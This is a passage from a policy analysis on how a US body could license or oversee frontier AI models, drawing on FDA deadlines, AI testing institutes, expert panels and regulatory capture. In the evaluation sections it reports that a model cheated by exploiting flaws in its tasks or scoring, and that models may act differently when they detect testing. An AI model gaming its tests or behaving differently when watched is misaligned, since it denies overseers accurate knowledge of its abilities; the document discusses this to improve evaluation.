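A legal deadline is the obvious way to keep an agency from falling behind, and the FDA has the best-studied one. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA agrees to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for urgently needed drugs and 12 months for most others. Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

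In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared new drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

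The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That July, Carpenter published his data. He admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that the corrections raised the rate of safety problems among the comparison drugs from 3 to 5 per cent, but that the near-deadline drugs still did worse.

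A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 and found that deadlines changed the timing of decisions. An urgently needed drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. Among 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

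FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this study as well, objecting in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained errors and left out other likely causes of the pattern. After correcting for these, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that most such problems cannot be seen in the data officials have during a review. If so, a longer review would not have caught them. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, had also found no significant rise in these warnings after 1992. That result is compatible with Carpenter's, since the fees paid for extra reviewers who may have improved other decisions.

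Two further studies support Carpenter. One followed 222 treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 and linked approval near a deadline to more safety events, according to Patient Care Online. The other, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), examined deadlines that no law imposes. It found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approved unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays, and that patients later reported more serious harm from these drugs. It estimated that the rush caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but it could not count the lives that earlier approval saved, so it drew no conclusion about whether the rush did more harm than good.

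Everyone in this dispute accepts that decisions pile up before a deadline. These decisions are probably linked to safety problems too, since more than one team has found a link, but its size is uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadline pressure does the most damage at the end of a review, when officials write the warnings and decide how to manage a drug's risks. For an AI model, the equivalent stage would be when officials decide what safeguards it must have, and a 30-day limit would leave very little time for that.

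If a review misses its deadline under a licensing system, the model stays off the market, so the developer loses sales and will press for a quick answer. Warner's bills would let the developer release the model even if testing is unfinished. Congress could allow one short extension with written reasons. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second look at some drugs approved in busy periods, and an AI agency could likewise retest models it had cleared during a rush.

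### Whether panels are slower

In experiments published in 2005, Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the economist John Morgan tested the common assumption that a panel will decide more slowly than a single administrator. Princeton students played two games, both alone and in groups of five. In one, a computer drew balls from an urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and players had to notice the change and name the colour, losing points for every extra draw they waited. In the other, players set interest rates in a simulated economy after an unannounced change in demand.

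Groups scored between 3 and 4 per cent higher than individuals in both experiments and were no slower. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority did not significantly slow them down. The economists repeated the interest-rate game with students at Berkeley, and groups again did better.

But Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much information players waited for, such as the number of balls drawn, and did not time the discussion. Their result is good evidence that groups don't demand more proof before acting, but weak evidence about how many days a commission would take to vote. The students were also in the same room, had the same information and wanted the same thing. Commissioners have different parties, staffs and priorities, and American law generally requires them to announce meetings a week ahead.

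A panel can also lose the ability to decide at all. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to vote from January 2017 until March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. An agency with a single head can usually keep running under an acting one. Congress could reduce the risk for an AI commission by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by letting the staff grant routine approvals while seats are empty.

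When a commission has enough members, their deliberation is rarely the slowest part of a review. The NRC's staff spent about 21 months on TerraPower's application, and the commissioners voted about three months later. An AI agency with a single head would need much the same technical work from its staff as a commission would.

### Changing the rules

Even with a quick route for individual models, an agency may judge them by old rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only through the full notice-and-comment process. Three or four models have typically led Epoch's index over a period of about 180 days, so if the process took that long, the new threshold might already need changing again.

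An agency can be slow even when it is exempt from that process. The Commerce Department can issue export controls without waiting for public comments, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China with immediate effect. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip designed to fall just below the limits. The department took a year to close the loophole. Officials still had to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and argue with the industry.

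Licensing can adapt quickly because the agency can write new conditions into the next licence, whereas a rule takes months to amend. If a developer discovers a new way for models to evade their safeguards, officials could ask the next applicant to test for it that same week. Developers would find such an agency less predictable, and those that had just received a licence might have an unfair advantage over those that applied a month later.

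An expert panel can revise its advice faster still, because advice needs no comment period. Making that advice binding is harder. When a federal agency adopts an outside body's standard in a rule, it normally adopts one dated edition and has to amend the rule to adopt the next. A licensing agency could avoid this by writing the panel's latest recommendations into each new licence.

### Acting in an emergency

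Two of the AI proposals include emergency powers, which do not depend on a finished review. They resemble existing powers in other industries.

| Power | Who acts | What they must find | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding aircraft | FAA administrator | An emergency in air safety that needs immediate action | Until the FAA lifts the order |
| Suspending a pesticide | EPA administrator | An imminent hazard and no time for a hearing | Until the EPA decides whether to cancel the product's registration |
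| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Sunstein's commission | The commissioners | An imminent or catastrophic threat | Not specified |

Senate negotiators considered a related power in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

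The FAA's record shows how much an agency's speed depends on evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane on January 5, 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It had the same legal power after the second 737 MAX crash on March 10, 2019, but it waited three days, saying it had not seen data linking the two crashes. By then, China and the European Union had already acted. The FAA did not need such data in the Alaska Airlines case because the hole in the plane was visible. A failure in an AI model may be more like the 737 MAX crashes, with obvious damage but a disputed cause.

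Officials may also lack the information they need for years. In August 2024 the EPA suspended DCPA, a weedkiller that could harm unborn babies, in its first emergency order of this kind in almost 40 years. The agency had the power to act within a day, but it had told the manufacturer in 2013 to study the chemical's effects on the thyroid and did not receive the study until 2022.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for evaluators' referrals deals with part of this problem, at least for the largest developers. The commerce secretary would then need people who could check the evaluator's finding at once. If a team took four weeks to test the model, as in the queue calculation, it would finish with 17 days left on the provisional order. If every team was busy, the order might lapse before the tests were finished. Each order must also set out the conditions for lifting it, so officials would need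 to know what would count as a fix as well as what had gone wrong.

The power to decide has to rest with someone who can be reached at night. That favours a body with a single head, but a commission can authorise its chairman to act alone, as the NRC's chairman can, until the other members are able to vote. A time limit on the chairman's order would help prevent a quarrel like the NRC's in 2011.

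Like a recall, an emergency order cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded. An emergency power is therefore far more useful if officials routinely get access to models before release. If they first see a model on the day its evaluator warns about it, they will spend much of the 45 days learning how it works.

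## Expertise: who can judge a frontier model

Before a commerce secretary suspends a model, she needs someone to tell her whether the danger is real. That person needs access to the model itself, because a developer's summary may leave out important information. They also have to test the model well enough to learn what it can do, and judge the developer's argument that its safeguards are good enough. A reviewer could be excellent at testing models but poor at judging safety arguments, or the reverse.

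Most people with these skills work in industry, but Britain and the United States have built official teams that test frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither team can deny a developer permission for anything, so their work shows what a government can do with expertise alone.

### Two official testing teams

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

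The American centre is much smaller. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because the centre also received a $10 million government loan to spend over two years.

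| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 in technical jobs | Less than a third of the British total |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers in one recent technical post | Ordinary federal scales stop a little short of $200,000 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
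| Leadership in autumn 2026 | A director, Henry de Zoete | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Public reports on models | Yes | None since June 2026 |

Britain makes exceptions to its civil service pay rules for its AI testers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, places the post outside the usual pay framework for digital staff. At the top grade, a "technical allowance" adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. For technical jobs, the institute can also hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas.

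The American centre also has a quicker way to hire. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* advertises a job under direct-hire authority, which agencies may use when they face a "severe shortage of candidates". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

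The top British salary is close to the ordinary federal ceiling at recent exchange rates, so pay explains little of the gap between the two teams, and the size of the budget explains more. Rep. Obernolte told the same hearing that the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, but his bill to establish it in statute provides $20 million. The 50 reviewers who could have handled the rush of releases in April 2026 would cost $25 million at the rate assumed earlier.

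Leadership turnover has also hurt the American team. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. At the British institute, Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but in November the careers page listed him as the former chief scientist.

Even so, the American centre has strong staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on three recent models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. British testing may be better, but the American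 centre can test in classified settings, and developers may not be free to publish what it finds there.

Having good staff doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will use their findings. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Neither the government nor the companies were legally required to consider them.

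### Access that a company or a president can withdraw

Testers need access to more than the public version of a model. That version may refuse to help with a cyberattack even though it is capable of carrying one out, and a clever user or someone who steals the model may find a way past the refusal. Developers therefore often give the American centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, under voluntary agreements like those they have with the British institute.

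Events in Britain in 2026 showed how fragile such agreements are. In June a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to the company, no organisation outside the United States had the model. His institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

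On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the access Britain had in the spring.

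The block lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that his government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list every model it had, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, as Reuters noted in The Indian Express story *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

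The best-funded testing team in the world could therefore lose early access to a model because of one request from a foreign government, and more money would not prevent that. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might launch elsewhere first, and the US government could still forbid the developer to share the model.

An American body would be in a stronger position because the leading Western developers are under US jurisdiction. A licensing agency would get access to models almost automatically, since a company that withheld its model would get no licence. Congress could also secure access without licensing by requiring it and heavily fining companies that refuse, as Senator Warner's bills would. Without such legal backing, an expert commission could study only what companies chose to show it.

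### What a test can measure

Access is of limited use if the tests are poor. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no public or private institution has yet assessed frontier models at scale.

The cost of testing can make it hard for an agency to judge a model. An AI agent that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed with more computing power, which gives it more time and more attempts. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests could make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A hostile state would not limit itself to a tester's budget. An agency that had to save on computing power might approve a dangerous model even if it followed its own procedure correctly.

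Tests also become obsolete as models improve. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A law that named this test to measure dangerous ability would have needed a new test after 14 months.

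The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps in view. An official could conclude that the puzzles were still a challenge for the model or that it had all but solved them, depending on which score they read.

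The clearest example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in a task or its scoring. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

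Suppose a law required special permission for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well below or far above that limit depending on the scoring rule, which few legislators would have thought to debate. The developer would argue for one rule and its critics for the other, and a court would have trouble calling either rule unreasonable.

A single number also leaves out the most useful finding, that the model cheated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Testers need to examine every step. That takes far longer than reading a score, which is another reason to have permanent staff with time to do it.

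Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a new oversight body should say plainly that confidence in its early results is only provisional, and that its charter should require it to keep revising its methods. Companies could lend technical staff to build shared testing tools, and government scholarships, given in return for years of public service, would bring in new testers. The group also wants evaluation to become a profession with stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that it isn't just a step toward a job at the companies.

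Creating a licensing agency or an expert commission doesn't by itself solve the measurement problem. An agency can run a laboratory and order a developer to do another experiment. A commission that meets a few times a year can't run tests itself, but it can criticise the agency's methods, which the staff who invented them may be slow to do. The weakest arrangement would be an agency with a fixed test written into law, because developers would learn to pass it and officials would have to accept the result.

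### Judging the developer's argument

No finite set of tests can cover everything users might do with a model, so a developer also has to argue that the gaps don't matter. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, sorts these arguments into types. The simplest is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. A fourth type relies on the judgement of other AI systems that the developer has good reason to trust.

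Each safety argument calls for different expertise. Checking that a model can't help build a virus takes a biologist who knows which steps are hard, and checking that controls would contain an AI agent takes a security engineer who will try to break them. Nobody has a reliable way to check that a capable model will behave well in situations its developer never tested, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested.

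A panel has an advantage because it can bring these fields together and its members don't have to defend the agency's past work. The reactor safeguards committee has served in this role for decades, but with the help of an evaluation by the regulator's own staff. A panel without such staff would depend on the developer's account, and could read 1,000 pages of it without learning which experiment the developer left out.

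### When an agency overrules its panel

At the FDA, panels have long advised in public while the agency makes the decisions. Its advisory committees, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists, question the FDA's staff and the company whose product is under review, then usually vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared advisory committees' votes with the FDA's decisions between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from its committees' advice 22 per cent of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, for example by refusing a drug the committee had supported.

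A later study suggests the opposite. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, looked at meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes. The FDA approved 97 per cent of the drugs and new uses that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. One likely reason for the difference is that Daval's team followed decisions until late 2022, which was long enough for companies to return with better evidence after a first refusal. The FDA could then accept that evidence without really overruling the committee.

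Both studies found that the FDA usually follows its panels, but neither can show how often it would have reached the same decision without consulting them. The FDA's staff and the panel read much the same evidence, so they would sometimes agree even if the votes had no influence.

The best-known departure concerns aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether one favourable trial was enough evidence that the drug worked, given that a second had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June, reasoning that it removed a protein from the brain and so would probably help. The agency had not asked the committee about that reasoning. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on Daval's study.

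The vote still had consequences. It gave doctors and insurers a public record of the experts' doubts, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, declined to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. A published warning about an AI model could likewise persuade banks and hospitals not to buy it, but it would not deter a customer who wanted the model for its dangerous ability.

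The FDA largely chooses when to consult its committees, and it has been consulting them less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug regulation, said he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs. The law on reactor safeguards is better because it requires the committee to review a new reactor whether or not the regulator wants a review. An AI law could require the same kind of review for any model that crosses a set threshold.

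### How good the experts' forecasts are

A panel that advises on thresholds or timetables has to predict what models will soon be able to do, and the record of such predictions is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a group of AI experts. In 2026 it concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

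The institute's earlier work also found that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of prediction in other fields, gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. That result alone doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with an 8.6 per cent chance do happen, but it fits the broader tendency the institute found. The generalists also did worse than the specialists, so replacing the experts with generalists would not have helped.

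If experts tend to underestimate AI progress, a commission that decided in 2027 which abilities would need a licence in 2030 would probably set its rules too late. The same experts may still be good at examining an existing model. That is a reason to use panels mainly to check evidence, and to make them revisit any forecast every few months.

### Which experts

The choice of members can decide what a panel concludes, because well-qualified experts disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all won the Turing Award. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio has warned governments about loss of control for several years. LeCun said in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

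Judging by who signed October's open letter, a panel of these three would probably vote two to one for compulsory containment standards. If the official choosing the panel replaced Bengio with an equally eminent researcher who shared LeCun's views, the vote would probably go the other way. In either case, the public would hear that leading experts had studied the question.

More discussion may not bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read each other's arguments and debate for weeks. By the end, both groups had barely changed their estimates. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. A committee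 that reported the midpoint, about 10 per cent, would be stating a view that neither group held.

American law already requires the views of a federal advisory committee's members to be "fairly balanced." That rules out the most blatantly one-sided committees, but someone still has to decide what balance means when one view is common among researchers and another is rare. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, which would widen the range of concerns represented but would not settle the technical dispute.

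Publishing dissents is probably a better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right members. Members of the reactor safeguards committee who disagree with the majority can attach their own comments to its letters. FDA committees publish their votes, and the chairman often asks members to explain them. The biosecurity board's reversal over the bird flu papers is easier to assess because Michael Osterholm's objections became public. An AI panel could also publish each member's numerical forecasts and check them a year later, so that officials could see which members' judgement had held up.

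Secrecy makes this harder for AI, because a dissent about a model's ability to attack power stations might itself help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing an evaluator's output into public ratings, findings only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels fixed from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. Under this system, a dissenting member could at least say publicly that the rating was too generous and leave the explanation in the classified file.

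## Capture: whose interests the body comes to serve

An agency and a commission both need experts, most of whom work in the AI industry or could easily get a job there. Both therefore risk capture, though in different ways.

Lobbying is the most visible route to capture. A company can argue its case to officials, threaten to sue them, and complain to the members of Congress who set their budget. Public-interest groups can do the same, but with much less money. Officials who depend on a company for information may have little way to check what it tells them. If companies fund the body directly, they can threaten to stop. Shared outlook is the hardest route to detect, because nobody has to ask for a favour. After years of working with engineers they respect, officials may come to see a delayed release much as the engineers do.

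The evidence on officials who later take industry jobs is mixed. In a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly linked the prospect of private work to tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. A licensing officer's job is closer to the patent examiner's, since both can please a future employer by approving its applications.

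| Route | Licensing agency | Expert commission |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Intense, because each decision is worth a lot to one company | Weaker, because companies can wait and lobby Congress over the report |
| Industry jobs | Staff may hope to work for an applicant | Members may work for a developer while they serve |
| Information | Can refuse a licence until it gets what it needs | Often has to accept what companies offer |
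| Funding | May depend on applicants' fees | Usually public, but members may have investments in the industry |
| Shared outlook | Develops over years of dealing with the same few companies | May exist from the first day, if members come from the industry |

### From Stigler's theory to a standard of proof

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer protection from competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters tolerate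 such arrangements because each loses too little to make the subject worth studying.

George Stigler's best-known example of capture was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also compared states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, which is where trucks competed with the railways most.

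A retrospective in ProMarket still finds the article worth reading but lists overclaiming as the first of its five core weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the way many of Stigler's followers argue. Almost any rule makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for a winner afterwards will find one. Under their stricter standard, anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

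- Say what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome.

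Moss and Carpenter distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. In their book's conclusion, they say they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. Abolishing an AI agency could therefore be a mistake even if it were somewhat too friendly to developers.

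New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that this standard of proof is exceptionally demanding, and notes that even those who proposed it doubt that any case indisputably meets it. They accept that they may miss some real capture. The standard is right for accusing an existing agency of capture, but Congress can build safeguards into a new one without meeting it.

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow has studied which precautions work. The traditional ones are to appoint several commissioners and protect them from dismissal, but Jotwell's review of her work notes that many agencies with both have still given in to industry pressure. She recommends adding others:

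- The agency sends its budget request directly to Congress.
- Its leaders must have relevant expertise and may not take jobs with the companies they regulated.
- Other federal agencies or the states share its authority, so a company has to win over more than one regulator.
- It publishes information that helps outsiders put pressure on companies, and gives public advocates a role inside the agency.

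Barkow contrasted the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had the traditional protections and a poor record, with the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had several of the others. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, saw the financial reforms that created the bureau as an unusual chance to test such theories. The bureau's later experience suggests that insulating an agency from industry may not protect it from a president. The bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, which makes it harder for banks to attack its budget through Congress, but in 2025 an acting director chosen by the president declined to request the next instalment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

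Her point about the states bears on the dispute over state AI laws. If federal officials became too friendly to developers, California could still enforce its own law, unless Congress had overridden it.

### Whether licences protect the companies that hold them

Stigler's theory predicts that large AI companies would welcome licences, and in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft did ask for them. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, makes the best case against their request in a Brookings article, where he calls a licence "an act of exclusion". Broadcasting licences were originally meant to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices as well as to prevent interference. Licence holders used the profits from their protected position to gain political influence, and got many of their obligations weakened or removed. He expects AI licences to enrich established companies in the same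 way.

The comparison is weakened by the scarcity of radio frequencies. Two stations can't use the same one in the same place, so a licence for one company keeps another out. But an AI agency could license every developer whose model passed.

A better argument is that the cost of getting a licence favours large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules that improve safety on balance can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to satisfy the FDA far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 financial reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell. Suppose an AI licence cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff. That would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million.

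Supporters reply that a law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act does this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. Stigler's own evidence suggests that politicians like such exemptions. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent.

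Revenue thresholds answer the objection for a small firm that wants to stay small. They do less for a well-funded newcomer that hopes to overtake OpenAI, because the newcomer would reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. They also don't help if the agency refuses to let anyone publish the weights of a powerful model. That refusal might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also protect companies that keep their weights secret from a free substitute, much as suppressing margarine would protect butter producers in Stigler's example.

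Neither a fall in the number of small developers nor faster approvals for large companies would settle whether a licensing agency had been captured. A licence could reduce both danger and competition, and an agency may need less time to review a company it knows well. In a mathematical model Carpenter published in 2004, a regulator that nobody had captured still gave some firms an advantage.

Signs that licences mainly protected incumbents would include longer delays for newcomers whose models did equally well on the same tests, or established companies fighting to keep a requirement that research had shown to be useless. If licences mainly protected the public, the agency would base refusals on test results and would sometimes refuse the largest companies. An agency could make this easier to check by publishing how long each review took and having a second team judge some applications without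 knowing the developer's name. Nobody has yet licensed frontier models, so both sides rely on evidence from other industries.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on whether private auditors report honestly when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. Under the rules, the regulator certified the auditors every two years and could remove them for false reports, and no audit firm could inspect the same factory for more than three years in a row.

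Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. When independent engineers repeated the tests, they found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, often just below it.

The experiment covered 473 factories in and around the state's two largest cities. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

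Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from picking better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

This is the best available evidence on how to organise private evaluators, and it raises a problem for the FRONTIER Act. The Act lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, and relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep the evaluators honest. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat and still filed false reports.

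The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each change supports the others. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover an honest audit, and repeat visits would have less effect if a reputation for leniency still attracted clients.

A pollution reading is also easier to check than an evaluation of an AI model. The engineers repeated readings using the same methods at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Two competent teams could test the same AI model and disagree in good faith. Gujarat's regulator also punished the worst polluters, which gave them a reason to clean up once it had accurate reports. An AI evaluator's honest report would do less good if officials could not act on it.

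### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging borrowers, who could take their business elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. Many financial rules also relied on ratings, so a bank that sold mortgage bonds needed good ratings for them.

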